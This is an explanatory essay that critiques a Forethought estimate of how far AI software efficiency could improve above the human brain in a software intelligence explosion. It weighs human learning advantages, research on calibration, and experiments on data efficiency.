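# Human learning advantages and estimates of how far AI software efficiency can improve

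## How the remaining room for software improvement is estimated

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast AI progress in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI software, and each improvement makes them better at finding the next one. "Software" here means everything besides more computing power that makes an AI system more capable: training algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, and techniques that let a trained model think for longer or use tools. How far the explosion could go depends on how much the software can still be improved.

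Nobody can directly measure how much more efficient AI software could become, so some forecasters start from the human brain. A person can become an expert in thirty years using little computation by the standards of AI training, which proves that learning can be at least that efficient. The forecasters then list ways an AI could learn better than a brain and multiply the estimated gains together. But human learning also has advantages. It draws on structure inherited from evolution, active exploration with a body, and teaching and culture, and it continues through life. If an AI can match one of these advantages only by using extra resources, the room for improvement above the human level is smaller than an estimate that counts only the AI's advantages.

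The central estimate comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper by Davidson and Houlden for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They start when a company deploys AI that can fully automate AI research, which they call ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). As an illustration, they suppose that ASARA replaces each human researcher at the company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They then hold the company's hardware constant and simulate the progress from better software alone. They estimate about a 60% chance that the resulting software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

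### Units, and why the ceiling matters

Forecasts of this kind use orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 3 OOMs is a factor of 1,000. The computation in a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers. The totals are so large that people abbreviate them, writing 1e24 for a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

Training efficiency measures how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. If a new algorithm reaches the old result with a tenth of the FLOP, training efficiency has risen by one order of magnitude (OOM). A developer can also use the same computation to train a more capable system. The research group Epoch AI defines effective compute as the physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. In an earlier framework that Davidson wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy,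 one FLOP spent with 2025 software might be worth ten spent with 2020 software.

Data efficiency measures how few examples a learner needs, regardless of how much computation it spends on each. It is separate from compute efficiency, and one can rise while the other falls. For example, a small model may take little computation to train but need far more text than a larger one.

Software cannot improve forever, since no program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert. Davidson and Houlden use the term "effective limits" for the point beyond which better software can no longer raise ability at a fixed amount of computation. In their growth model, the return on research effort shrinks as software nears these limits and reaches zero there, so low limits end an explosion early however fast it starts. Since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, they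 count each order of magnitude (OOM) of remaining room as one year of AI progress at the recent pace. Ten years of progress in one year would therefore require limits more than 10 OOMs away, and research would have to keep producing gains until software is close to them.

### From ASARA up to the human baseline

Forethought splits the distance into two parts, the gap between ASARA and human learning and the gap between human learning and the limits. The human baseline needs only one multiplication. The authors take the brain to do the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second and let a lifetime of learning last thirty years, or about 1e9 seconds:

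1e15 FLOP per second × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP.

The count includes every second of those thirty years, sleep and idle afternoons among them.

The figure for the brain agrees with Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, considered four methods of estimation and thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities. How much computation would be enough is a separate question from how much the brain actually uses. He compared the exercise to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one, which gives a sufficient number but doesn't show how many fewer a better builder could use. He also warned that the idea of a brain's "equivalent" in FLOP per second needs clarifying before anyone can estimate it.

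For ASARA, Davidson and Houlden assume a training run of 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what they cite as the largest run an AI company could manage by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the 1e24 FLOP for a person, so ASARA would be 4 OOMs less training-efficient. The comparison is fair only if ASARA and a human expert do equally useful research per FLOP once trained. Davidson and Houlden argue that this follows roughly from how they defined ASARA. A company that trains at 1e21 FLOP per second could run the finished system on the same hardware. At 1e15 FLOP per second for each human-equivalent worker, it would have a million workers. This is close to the 900,000 implied by the definition, under which a company with 1,000 researchers could replace each one with 30 systems working at 30 times human speed.

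They call this "a very toy calculation" and widen the estimate from 4 OOMs to a range of 2 to 6, because both the size of ASARA's training run and the brain's computation are uncertain. Any error in this estimate carries over in full to the final total. The gap grows to 5 OOMs if the brain performs 1e14 FLOP per second, which lowers the baseline to 1e23 FLOP, and shrinks to 3 if the brain performs 1e16.

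People also learn from much less data than AI models do. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) between birth and adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. In September 2026 Forethought put the difference at 5 to 6 OOMs. This gap in data efficiency cannot be substituted for the 2 to 6 OOMs above, which concern computation. The brain uses a lot of computation on each data point. Davidson and Houlden count it as taking in about one data point a second, which works out to about 1e15 FLOP each.

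### Seven ways to learn better than a brain

The estimate includes seven gains above the human baseline. Three concern the data that a brain learns from, and four concern the way it learns.

The brain's largest disadvantage by far is that a human life supplies too little data. A brain has perhaps 1e14 synapses, which Davidson and Houlden treat as its parameters, but at one data point a second it receives only about 1e9 data points in thirty years. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, language models do best with around 20 tokens per parameter, and by that standard the brain has far too many parameters for its data. A smaller learner with more data could reach the same performance with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less computation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance for a brain may be very different from the best balance for a language model. They still find it very plausible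 that biology forced a poor one, because animals don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years. They estimate that a better balance would improve efficiency by 10 to 100,000 times.

Much of what a person learns is also irrelevant to their field of expertise. Someone who becomes an expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on focused, relevant study, and probably much less, excluding lessons in subjects like poetry and history. An AI could study 24 hours a day, which alone gives a factor of 3. Davidson and Houlden estimate a gain of "at least" 3 to 10 times. This estimate depends on their baseline of 1e24 FLOP, which covers all thirty years and so counts every hour away from the subject as waste.

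The relevant hours could also be better spent. People learn much faster from an outstanding teacher who has worked hard on the material than from an ordinary textbook. During an intelligence explosion, AI systems could prepare still better material, including demonstrations of work beyond any human's ability. The authors guess that better material would give a gain of at least 3-fold, and plausibly 300-fold.

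Physical constraints limit the brain's design. Signals travel slowly through its three-dimensional tissue. The brain also cannot use the same set of weights in several places at once, a technique called weight sharing that transformers, the standard design for language models, depend on. And a synapse changes only in response to what happens near it, whereas the usual training method for artificial networks calculates how every weight should change to reduce the overall error. Freedom from these constraints might improve efficiency by 3 to 100 times.

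This is also the only place in the list where Davidson and Houlden weigh drawbacks for AI against the advantages. First, computer chips have their own constraints, such as how quickly a processor can fetch data from memory. Second, evolution shaped the brain's hardware and learning methods together over a very long time, and a software explosion on existing chips could not develop the two together. They do not quantify either drawback. The low end of the range presumably allows for both, but they do not show how.

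People also differ a great deal in ability, which suggests that the brain's design could still be improved. Davidson and Houlden suppose that combining the best human gene variants and making more changes of the same kind might add over 100 IQ points. To convert IQ into computation, they use a rough rule that doubling the computation used in a lifetime of human learning would add about 30 points. A gain of 100 points is therefore equivalent to a little over three doublings, or about 10 times the computation. Their range is 3 to 10 times.

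Beyond such tuning, there may be fundamentally better learning algorithms. Evolution searches blindly and sometimes leaves absurd results in place, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it began. The genome also limits how complicated the brain's learning algorithm can be, to about 1e9 bits by the paper's estimate. AI researchers could write a much more complicated algorithm, or build knowledge directly into a program so that it doesn't have to learn it. The paper estimates that these advantages could improve efficiency by 3 to 30 times.

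The last factor is coordination. People work together through language, which is slow and loses detail. Copies of an AI could instead share their internal states, the long strings of numbers a network uses to represent what it is processing. The authors guess that this would give a further 3- to 10-fold improvement. Unlike the other factors, it raises what a team can achieve without making each learner more efficient.

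| Listed gain | Factor | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data than a lifetime supplies | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| More of the data relevant | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better data | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
| Going beyond the best human variation | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| **All seven multiplied** | **about 7,300 to 90 trillion** | **4–14** |

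Multiplying factors is the same as adding their OOMs, so the bottom row is the sum of the last column. The lack of data accounts for more than a third of the high end.

### The cut to 10 OOMs and the total

Davidson and Houlden do not use the full range. The high end struck them as extreme, and they suspected that some of the gains overlap, so that the product counts them twice. It is easy to see where that might happen: better data and more relevant data shade into each other, and a better learning algorithm might be better precisely because it escapes the brain's physical constraints. They therefore lower the top from 14 OOMs to 10. Adding the gap between ASARA and the human baseline gives the published total:

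- low end: 2 + 4 = 6 OOMs
- high end: 6 + 10 = 16 OOMs

In the simulations every value between 6 and 16 is equally likely, which puts the median at 11.

The figure of 10 OOMs is a rough judgement. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on the forum LessWrong, a reader added up the upper ends and got 14 OOMs, where the text then had 12. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the 10, so the allowance for overlap and implausibility doubled from 2 OOMs to 4 without any new argument for it. He also reran the model with 16 OOMs as the upper end of the gains beyond the brain, and the change mattered most for the most dramatic forecasts. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points from around 15%. The chance of fifteen years' progress in four months rose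 from almost nothing to about 10%.

The lower figure has some support even if the gains don't overlap, because a total of 14 OOMs requires all seven gains to be at the top of their guessed ranges. If each gain is spread evenly over its range in OOMs and the seven are independent, the total centres on 9 OOMs and has about a 90% chance of falling between roughly 7 and 11. A total of only 4 is unlikely for the same reason. These estimates depend on the individual ranges being right.

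The paper describes the distance to the limits as a "massive remaining uncertainty" that involves a fair amount of guesswork, and it cautions readers against taking more than one significant figure of the results seriously. A critic on LessWrong asked why better algorithms should be worth 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million, given that the known laws of physics hardly constrain the answer. Davidson replied that this item was a slot for all other possible improvements, that it was "especially ungrounded", and that a much wider range would be fair. He had collected the gains by interviewing people and asking them to guess at sizes. He defended three of the seven, the shortage of data, the share of it that is relevant, and the variation between humans, as more transparent because a reader can see roughly where the numbers come from. Those three supply half of the total, 2 of the 4 orders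 of magnitude at the low end and 7 of the 14 at the high end, and the rest comes from informed guesses.

The paper's OOMs measure gains "upwards", meaning more ability from the same training computation. The paper predicts much tighter limits on gains "downwards", meaning the same ability from less computation, because nobody could train a human-level system with the few operations that GPT-4 needs to produce a single token. As a reason to doubt a high ceiling, the paper cites Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency had improved by about 2 OOMs for GPT-2, and its lack of examples of much larger gains. But Epoch AI measured how much less computation developers needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which is a downward gain. When a reader pointed this out, Davidson accepted that it weakened the case against a high ceiling. The same reader noted that the cost of transistors fell by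 about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005.

### Other estimates, before and since

A shorter research note, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), estimates about 12 OOMs for software. It starts from GPT-6, then still a future model, and assumes 1e29 FLOP for its training, which puts the gap to the human baseline at 5 OOMs. Adding Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 OOMs gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. This doesn't independently support the paper's median of 11, because both estimates include the same 4 to 10 OOMs. They differ by 1 OOM only because the note starts from a model with ten times the training computation.

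Work published in 2026 mostly addresses parts of the estimate, such as the pace of software progress so far, rather than the total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, gathers three estimates in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 6 to 8 months. At that rate, 11 OOMs would take between 18 and 24 years. Epoch AI's best guess, published since then, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. A tenfold rate would reduce the time to 11 years. It would also mean a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, far more than the 2 OOMs that Davidson and Houlden had taken as the historical figure.

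Epoch AI's writer doubted that algorithms alone explained a millionfold gain, since the two models look fairly similar, and suggested that it also came from better training data and from algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. In one set of experiments, the transformer beat an older design, the LSTM, by a factor of 6.3 at 1e15 FLOP and by 26 at 3e16. If much of past progress came from algorithms like this, it depended on growing hardware, which a software explosion by definition lacks. In that case, past trends would be a poor guide to how quickly research on fixed hardware could approach the limits of software efficiency, though those limits could still be far off.

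Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that developers have so far improved data mostly by extracting what human experts already know or have built. Above the level of the best humans there is nothing left to extract, so AI systems would have to use scarce computation to construct better examples from scratch. The range of 3 to 300 times for data quality includes demonstrations of superhuman work, so reaching its upper part now looks likely to take more computation than it seemed to in 2025. Davidson does not revise the range, and he would be surprised if data problems of all kinds more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

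Opinions on the first part of the estimate, the gain from today's methods to human efficiency, have if anything diverged further. The neuroscience-minded AI researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that a human-level system could run, and even train from scratch, on "one consumer gaming GPU". The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports his guess but argues nearly the reverse. It attributes much of the human advantage to what a person already knows when starting a new task, and argues that most of the plausible ways to close the gap in data efficiency would need more computation than leading systems now use. Byrnes replied in the comments that his guess rests mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs, and only secondarily on how little data it needs.

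## What a list of AI advantages leaves out, and when that matters

All seven listed gains favour AI because Davidson asked his interviewees how efficiency could improve beyond the level of the brain. As he explained on LessWrong, he then had others review the guesses, and one reviewer pointed out that there could be further, fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm. Davidson agreed and added an item for them, because leaving them out would have biased the estimate in the conservative direction.

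Davidson does not mention asking the matching question of what a brain does better than an AI. The list includes only two drawbacks for AI, chip constraints and the missing joint evolution of hardware and learning, and both appear only as qualifications to one of the gains. Davidson also treats the outcome of the interviews as evidence. He wrote that they might have revealed no significant room for improvement over the brain, but instead they revealed several improvements that could be large. This is a fair reason to think that large gains exist, but a weaker reason to think that AI comes out far ahead on balance, because people answer the question they are asked. For example, engineers asked how a car could outperform a horse would mention speed and endurance, but few would add that a horse can feed itself by grazing along the road.

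### Experiments on one-sided reasoning

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether people become overconfident because they neglect evidence against their own answers. They asked paid volunteers general-knowledge questions with two answers to choose from, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right.

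In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in this ordinary way. They then answered ten more, writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer before choosing. In the second experiment, 200 people chose first. One group then wrote one reason for their choice, another wrote one reason against it, and the rest wrote one of each.

| Reasons that participants wrote | Overconfidence, without and with reasons (percentage points) | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
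|---|---|---|
| All they could find, on both sides | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One for their choice | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One against their choice | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Overconfidence here is the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probability and the share of correct answers at each level of confidence, so zero is perfect. Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people already think of such reasons unprompted. Writing a single contrary reason significantly improved calibration, although the fall in overconfidence was small enough to be due to chance. People also found contrary reasons hard to produce. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people asked for them because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons.

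The group that wrote one reason for their answer and one against it did not improve significantly. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the group's contrary reasons often only qualified the supporting ones. The two drawbacks in Davidson and Houlden's list also qualify the advantages it gives. Even after people in the first experiment had written out both sides, their confidence rose with the total strength of the reasons for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56) and was almost unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it.

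In their 1994 paper on support theory, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people judge an event more likely when its description "unpacks" it into the particular ways it could happen. The interviews unpacked AI's advantages into separate items, each with its own guess, but left the human advantages unnamed, as part of the remainder.

None of this shows how many OOMs to correct the estimate by, because the volunteers answered quiz questions with known answers, whereas Davidson's interviewees were guessing at magnitudes that nobody can yet check. The remedy, prompting people to consider the alternative, carries over better. *Known Unknowns* (2015) lists it among techniques that tend to improve calibration, along with appointing a team member to argue the other side. It does not always work. Lawyers who wrote down why they might miss their goals in a case did not become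 better calibrated. But it takes little effort, and for Forethought's estimate it would mean asking in equal detail what human learners do better.

### The opposite complaint

Readers of the paper mostly complained that its range was too low. The reader who corrected the sum did not find 14 OOMs extreme, because the question concerns the limits of arbitrarily advanced technology, for which there are few reference points. That reader also noted that the paper estimates the gain from more relevant data at "at least" 3 to 10 times, so 10 is not really an upper end. Another reader questioned the upper ends for both better algorithms and better data. The paper acknowledges that the gains from freedom from the brain's physical constraints and from fundamentally better algorithms could each exceed its upper estimates.

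In reply, Davidson compared the brain's energy efficiency with a physical limit. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5e13 FLOP per joule. He estimated that Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, would allow about 3e19, which puts the brain about 6 OOMs from the limit. But this limit applies to the energy hardware uses and doesn't constrain how much a learner can get out of each operation.

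If the upper ends are too low, the range should extend higher. If the list omits human advantages that AI cannot match efficiently, the whole range should move down by the size of those advantages. These complaints don't cancel out, because someone who accepts both could end up with a range wider than Forethought's in both directions.

### When a human advantage becomes an offset

It would be a mistake to subtract every human advantage from the total. The human baseline of 1e24 FLOP describes a person who already has inherited instincts, a body, teachers and a brain that keeps learning. If these make the person's learning 1,000 times as efficient, the saving is already in the 1e24. The seven gains then estimate how much better an AI could do, on the assumption that it starts with everything the person has. A human advantage reduces the estimate only where that assumption fails:

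room above the human level = sum of listed gains − sum of offsets

Each offset is the extra computation, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), that AI needs because it lacks a human advantage. Its size depends on how AI could obtain a substitute. The examples below use invented numbers. The listed gains total 7 OOMs, and a company has 1e28 FLOP for a training run. With no offset, the run is equivalent to 1e35 FLOP of human-style learning.

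Some human advantages may take no extra compute to copy. Suppose a child learns ten times as efficiently because of an inductive prior, an inborn assumption that the world is made of separate objects. If researchers can build the same prior into a network's design without increasing the compute needed to train it, the AI has the advantage too. The offset is then zero, and the run still counts as 1e35. It would be wrong to subtract 1 OOM for the child's evolved head start, or to add 1 OOM because the AI now shares it.

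Developers can match other human advantages once and reuse the result, because copying a finished network takes almost no compute. Suppose that finding a good starting structure takes 1e28 FLOP, as much as the training run itself. If only one run uses the structure, the total compute doubles and the offset is 0.3 OOMs. If ten runs use it, the search adds a tenth to the compute for each, and the offset falls to 0.04 OOMs. A one-off search like this barely lowers the limit, but it can delay reaching it, which may matter more. At 1e21 FLOP per second, the rate in Davidson and Houlden's toy calculation, the search would occupy all the company's training hardware for about four months, a third of an explosion that lasts a year.

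A human advantage creates a lasting offset when AI must use a fixed share of every run's computation to make up for it. Suppose nine-tenths of a 1e28 FLOP run has to go to simulated practice, to replace experience that a person gets from the world. Only 1e27 FLOP remains for the learning that the seven gains multiply, so the run is equivalent to 1e34 FLOP instead of 1e35, an offset of 1 OOM. If the practice instead took 1e23 FLOP regardless of the run's size, it would use only one part in 100,000 of this run's computation.

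Humans may also have advantages that no amount of computation can match. Suppose mastering a craft takes ten times as much information as anyone has recorded about it, and reworking the records can make them at most as useful as records four times their size. Raising the AI's compute budget from 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP would still leave it short by a factor of 2.5. This shortfall can't be expressed in OOMs of compute, so the estimate would need a separate ceiling for abilities that depend on the missing information. The effect on a software explosion would depend on how much AI research relies on those abilities.

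### Weaknesses today and weaknesses at the limit

Many of AI's current weaknesses do not affect the ceiling, because the estimate already includes them in the gap of 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and the human baseline. With the middle value of 4 OOMs for that gap and the 7 OOMs of listed gains, the total is 11. Suppose AI uses 100 times more computation than necessary because it cannot learn continuously as people do. If better software can fix this, the weakness accounts for 2 of the 4 OOMs below the human baseline, and the total stays at 11 because fixing it is part of the progress that the explosion would make. If no software can fix it, AI reaches its limit 2 OOMs early and the total is 9.

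Evidence that current models lack some human ability is therefore not enough to establish an offset. There must also be a reason to think that better software could not supply the ability with the same amount of computation, and that reason must involve something software cannot change, such as how fast real events unfold, the design of existing chips, or information that nobody has collected. Showing that an AI already performs as well as a person does not settle the matter either. ASARA by definition does research as well as human experts, but in the toy calculation its training takes 10,000 times the computation.

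### Data efficiency is a different quantity

By age 13, a child has heard about 100 million words, according to the round figure used by BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Leading open models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Counting a word as one token, even the lower figure is 150,000 times as much text as the child hears, a difference of 5.2 OOMs. People's modest need for data can therefore look like one very large offset to AI's advantages.

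The difference in computation is much smaller. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP per second would perform about 3.8e23 FLOP in twelve years. Training a network takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters would use 9e25 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 240 times the child's total, or 2.4 OOMs. This gap is 2.8 OOMs smaller than the gap in data because the brain performs over 600 times as much computation per word as the model does, though much of that computation is used for seeing, moving and other activities.

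Subtracting 5.2 OOMs from Forethought's total would therefore overstate the cost in computation and treat a weakness of present systems as permanent.

Text is also only a small part of what a child takes in. The 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4e15 bits of information in twelve years, and that a text corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6e14 bits. By this measure, the child has roughly 15 times as much data as a model trained on that corpus. Byrnes doubted that the visual stream explains much. He wrote in the comments that people who are blind from birth, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need a missing sense. He added that a fair comparison should also count the images on which leading models train.

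Data efficiency affects the estimate when useful data runs out. The largest listed gain depends on giving AI more data than a person gets in a lifetime. If AI can't get that much, it has to learn more from the data it has. If that takes extra computation in every run, it offsets the gain.

### Would closing the data gap take more computation?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* answers that it mostly would. Part of the essay's case is that a larger network needs less data to reach a given level of performance. It puts the human brain at about 150 trillion synapses, some 15 times the rumoured parameter count of one of the largest models. Because a lifetime supplies so little experience, evolution would have favoured a network far too big for its data, which wastes computation but makes good use of each observation.

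Davidson and Houlden count the same imbalance, a network too large for the data it learns from, as the brain's greatest weakness. They estimate that an AI that avoids it would gain 1 to 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in efficiency. According to the essay, the oversized network is part of the reason people learn from so little data. If both are right, an AI cannot get the whole gain and also keep the brain's data efficiency.

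The essay's other mechanisms also tend to require extra computation. An agent that practises inside a learned simulation of its environment has to run that simulation. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model learns to write one document from another on a similar subject, and developers then train a model on the documents it writes. For models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement on question-answering tests that 20 times as much original text would have given. Finding pairs of similar documents, training the model to write from them and generating the new documents all took extra computation.

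Some methods, however, save both data and computation. In one experiment that the essay describes, researchers first trained a language model on about 160 million tokens of abstract patterns generated on a grid by simple rules. The model then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast and ended up predicting it better. According to the essay, such easy wins will probably run out, and further gains in data efficiency will then increasingly require more computation.

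Byrnes disagreed in the comments. He accepted that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a self-driving system's entire training, since the teenager also has a lifetime of experience. But he argued that no known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books. If one existed, he wrote, companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than what they do now. The essay's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing agent could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That agent would need over 1,000 times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. The author agreed that some algorithmic ideas are still missing and expected those ideas to require more computation too, but admitted that this expectation might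 reflect a lack of imagination.

Byrnes grants that the explanation based on size is coherent, but he thinks it is wrong. Brains keep learning, do not learn by imitation the way language models do, and have circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

This disagreement affects the size of the offset. If human data efficiency comes from an undiscovered algorithm, AI could copy it without extra compute once someone finds it, and the offset would be close to zero. If it comes from a huge network, constant replay and simulation, AI would need extra compute in every run.

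The human baseline limits how far the essay's argument extends. That baseline is 1e24 FLOP, about a ninetieth of the compute used by the trillion-parameter model in the example above. A learner can therefore be highly data-efficient with a modest amount of total compute, at least if it starts with what evolution provides. The essay's conclusion holds for the mechanisms it surveys but may not hold for every possible one.

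### What extra computation has bought so far

Experiments with a fixed amount of text give a rough estimate of how much computation it takes to improve data efficiency. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel estimates a person hears and reads by adulthood, and looked for the lowest loss that unlimited computation could achieve. Loss is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen. Repeating the text or enlarging the network reduced loss at first, but eventually loss rose again because the models were fitting the training text too closely.

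Stronger weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, solved this problem. The best value for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With the right setting for each size, larger networks kept improving, but towards a floor. The researchers fitted the curve

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. On this curve, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 3.43. Training several smaller models separately and averaging their predictions worked better. Three models of 300 million parameters each already beat that floor, and with well-chosen settings an unlimited number of them would reach 3.27. Increasing both the size and the number of models to infinity gave the best floor of all. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match it.

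That is 0.7 OOMs of data efficiency, and getting near it took a lot of computation. The best single model of 300 million parameters made 16 passes over the text. Training eight such models takes 128 times the computation of one model making one pass, or 2.1 OOMs more, and eight models still fall short of the infinite limit. Kim and colleagues compressed eight models into one that kept 83% of the benefit. The compressed model takes less computation to run, but the developer still has to train the eight models first.

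The ceiling also appears to fall as models grow. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and estimated how much a repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one. They extended the usual formula for loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The other letters, apart from η, are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The factor η is the value of a repeated token, from 0 for useless to 1 for as good as new. They found that it follows

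η = (R*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R*)),

where r is the number of extra passes over the text. R* is a ceiling, the most that any number of repeats can add, as a multiple of the original text. Their fitted values put R* at about 4 for a model of 600 million parameters with 20 fresh tokens per parameter. Four extra passes would then make the text worth 3.5 times its size, for 5 times the computation. Sixteen extra passes would make it worth 4.9 times its size, for 17 times the computation. Repeating it forever would bring the total only to 5. For a model of 14 million parameters with the same ratio of text to parameters, R* is about 19.

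Developers have often relied on an earlier result, summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh data. When Qin and colleagues extrapolated their formula, four passes were best only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on the standard amount of data for their size. Fewer passes were better for larger models or more data. Having another model paraphrase the text helped small models most, and the extrapolation suggests that this stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. Their figures leave out the computation needed to write the paraphrases, so the true total is higher.

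Their formula levels off, so it may overstate the value of repeated text. According to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), continued training on the same text eventually makes a model worse. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) predicts that when computation is used optimally on a fixed stock of text, loss is lowest near the point where a repeated token is worth half as much as a fresh one.

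Training on repeated data may also take longer. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that it works better with small batches, where the model updates its parameters after seeing less text. Small batches are harder to divide among many processors, so using more chips to meet a deadline may produce a worse model. During a software explosion, a company would have a fixed number of chips and a strong reason to hurry.

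Better methods reduce the training needed to improve data efficiency. One recent recipe trains a series of models, each learning partly from the one before, and combines their predictions. It needed about 56 passes to match a strong group of models that had used 256 in total. In a test with 100 million tokens and a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the recipe and earlier improvements together reached nearly 13 times the data efficiency of the baseline, or 1.1 OOMs. That is still a small part of a gap of more than 5 OOMs.

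So far, the measurements support the essay's side of the dispute. Known methods take a lot of extra computation to achieve a small gain in data efficiency, and past some point more computation brings no further gain. But the experiments used small models trained on web text, and nearly all the methods work by repeating or rewording that text. Byrnes considers such methods largely irrelevant to comparing people with AI, because a person replaying a memory is not taking in anything new at the time. The experiments cannot rule out a different kind of learner that gets more out of each example from the start.

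### Which gains the human advantages could shrink

An AI may use part of one of its own advantages to make up for a human advantage it lacks. For instance, if it replaces inborn knowledge with ten times as much data, the first 1 OOM of the gain from extra data only brings it level with the person, and only the rest counts as an improvement. The table shows where each human advantage could reduce the estimate in this way. The human advantages also overlap. Curiosity, for example, is both inherited and a reason people explore, so adding up the offsets risks double counting, just as adding up the gains does.

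| Human advantage | Listed gains it could shrink | What would make it an offset |
|---|---|---|
| Structure inherited from evolution | Better learning algorithms; freedom from the brain's physical constraints | AI cannot copy the structure, or has to search for it again with each new design |
| Active exploration with a body | More data than a lifetime supplies; more of the data relevant | Useful experience takes computation to simulate, or arrives only at the speed of real events |
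| Teaching and culture | Better data; better coordination | Material beyond what people have recorded takes computation to create and check |
| Learning that continues through life | Better learning algorithms; better coordination | Each update needs costly retraining, or copies cannot cheaply combine what they have learned |

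## What evolution gives the human learner

A newborn's brain already has an organised structure, drives and a way of learning from experience. Natural selection shaped these over hundreds of millions of years, and the human baseline of 1e24 FLOP does not include that process. An AI that needs something equivalent has to get it from its designers, an earlier AI or extra training.

### What a brain can inherit

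Genes influence how brain cells grow and which kinds of cell they connect to. These wiring rules can produce skilled behaviour with hardly any practice. A foal, for example, stands and walks within hours of birth.

Other inherited structure affects how a brain interprets what it senses. When it gives a learner the right expectations, the learner has fewer possibilities to rule out. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report on when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", gives likely examples: babies may be born with an idea of what faces look like, a feel for the structure of human language, some intuitive physics, and an expectation that the visual world consists of separate objects with edges.

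Drives such as hunger, pain and the wish for company determine which outcomes a child tries to repeat or avoid, and so what the child spends time learning, though they contain no facts about the world.

Finally, genes determine the learning rule, which is how a synapse changes in response to the activity around it. A better learning rule helps with everything a child learns, unlike an inborn idea of faces, which saves the child from learning one thing. This difference affects how much an AI loses by lacking the same inheritance.

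### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome can hold 6e9 bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain has around 1e11 neurons and 1e14 synapses. Recording which neuron each synapse connects to would take about 37 bits per synapse, or 3.7e15 bits for the whole brain. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it doesn't include the strength of each connection.

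Genes can only supply rules that apply to huge numbers of cells at once. Cotra describes evolution as searching among small genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller space than all possible large brains.

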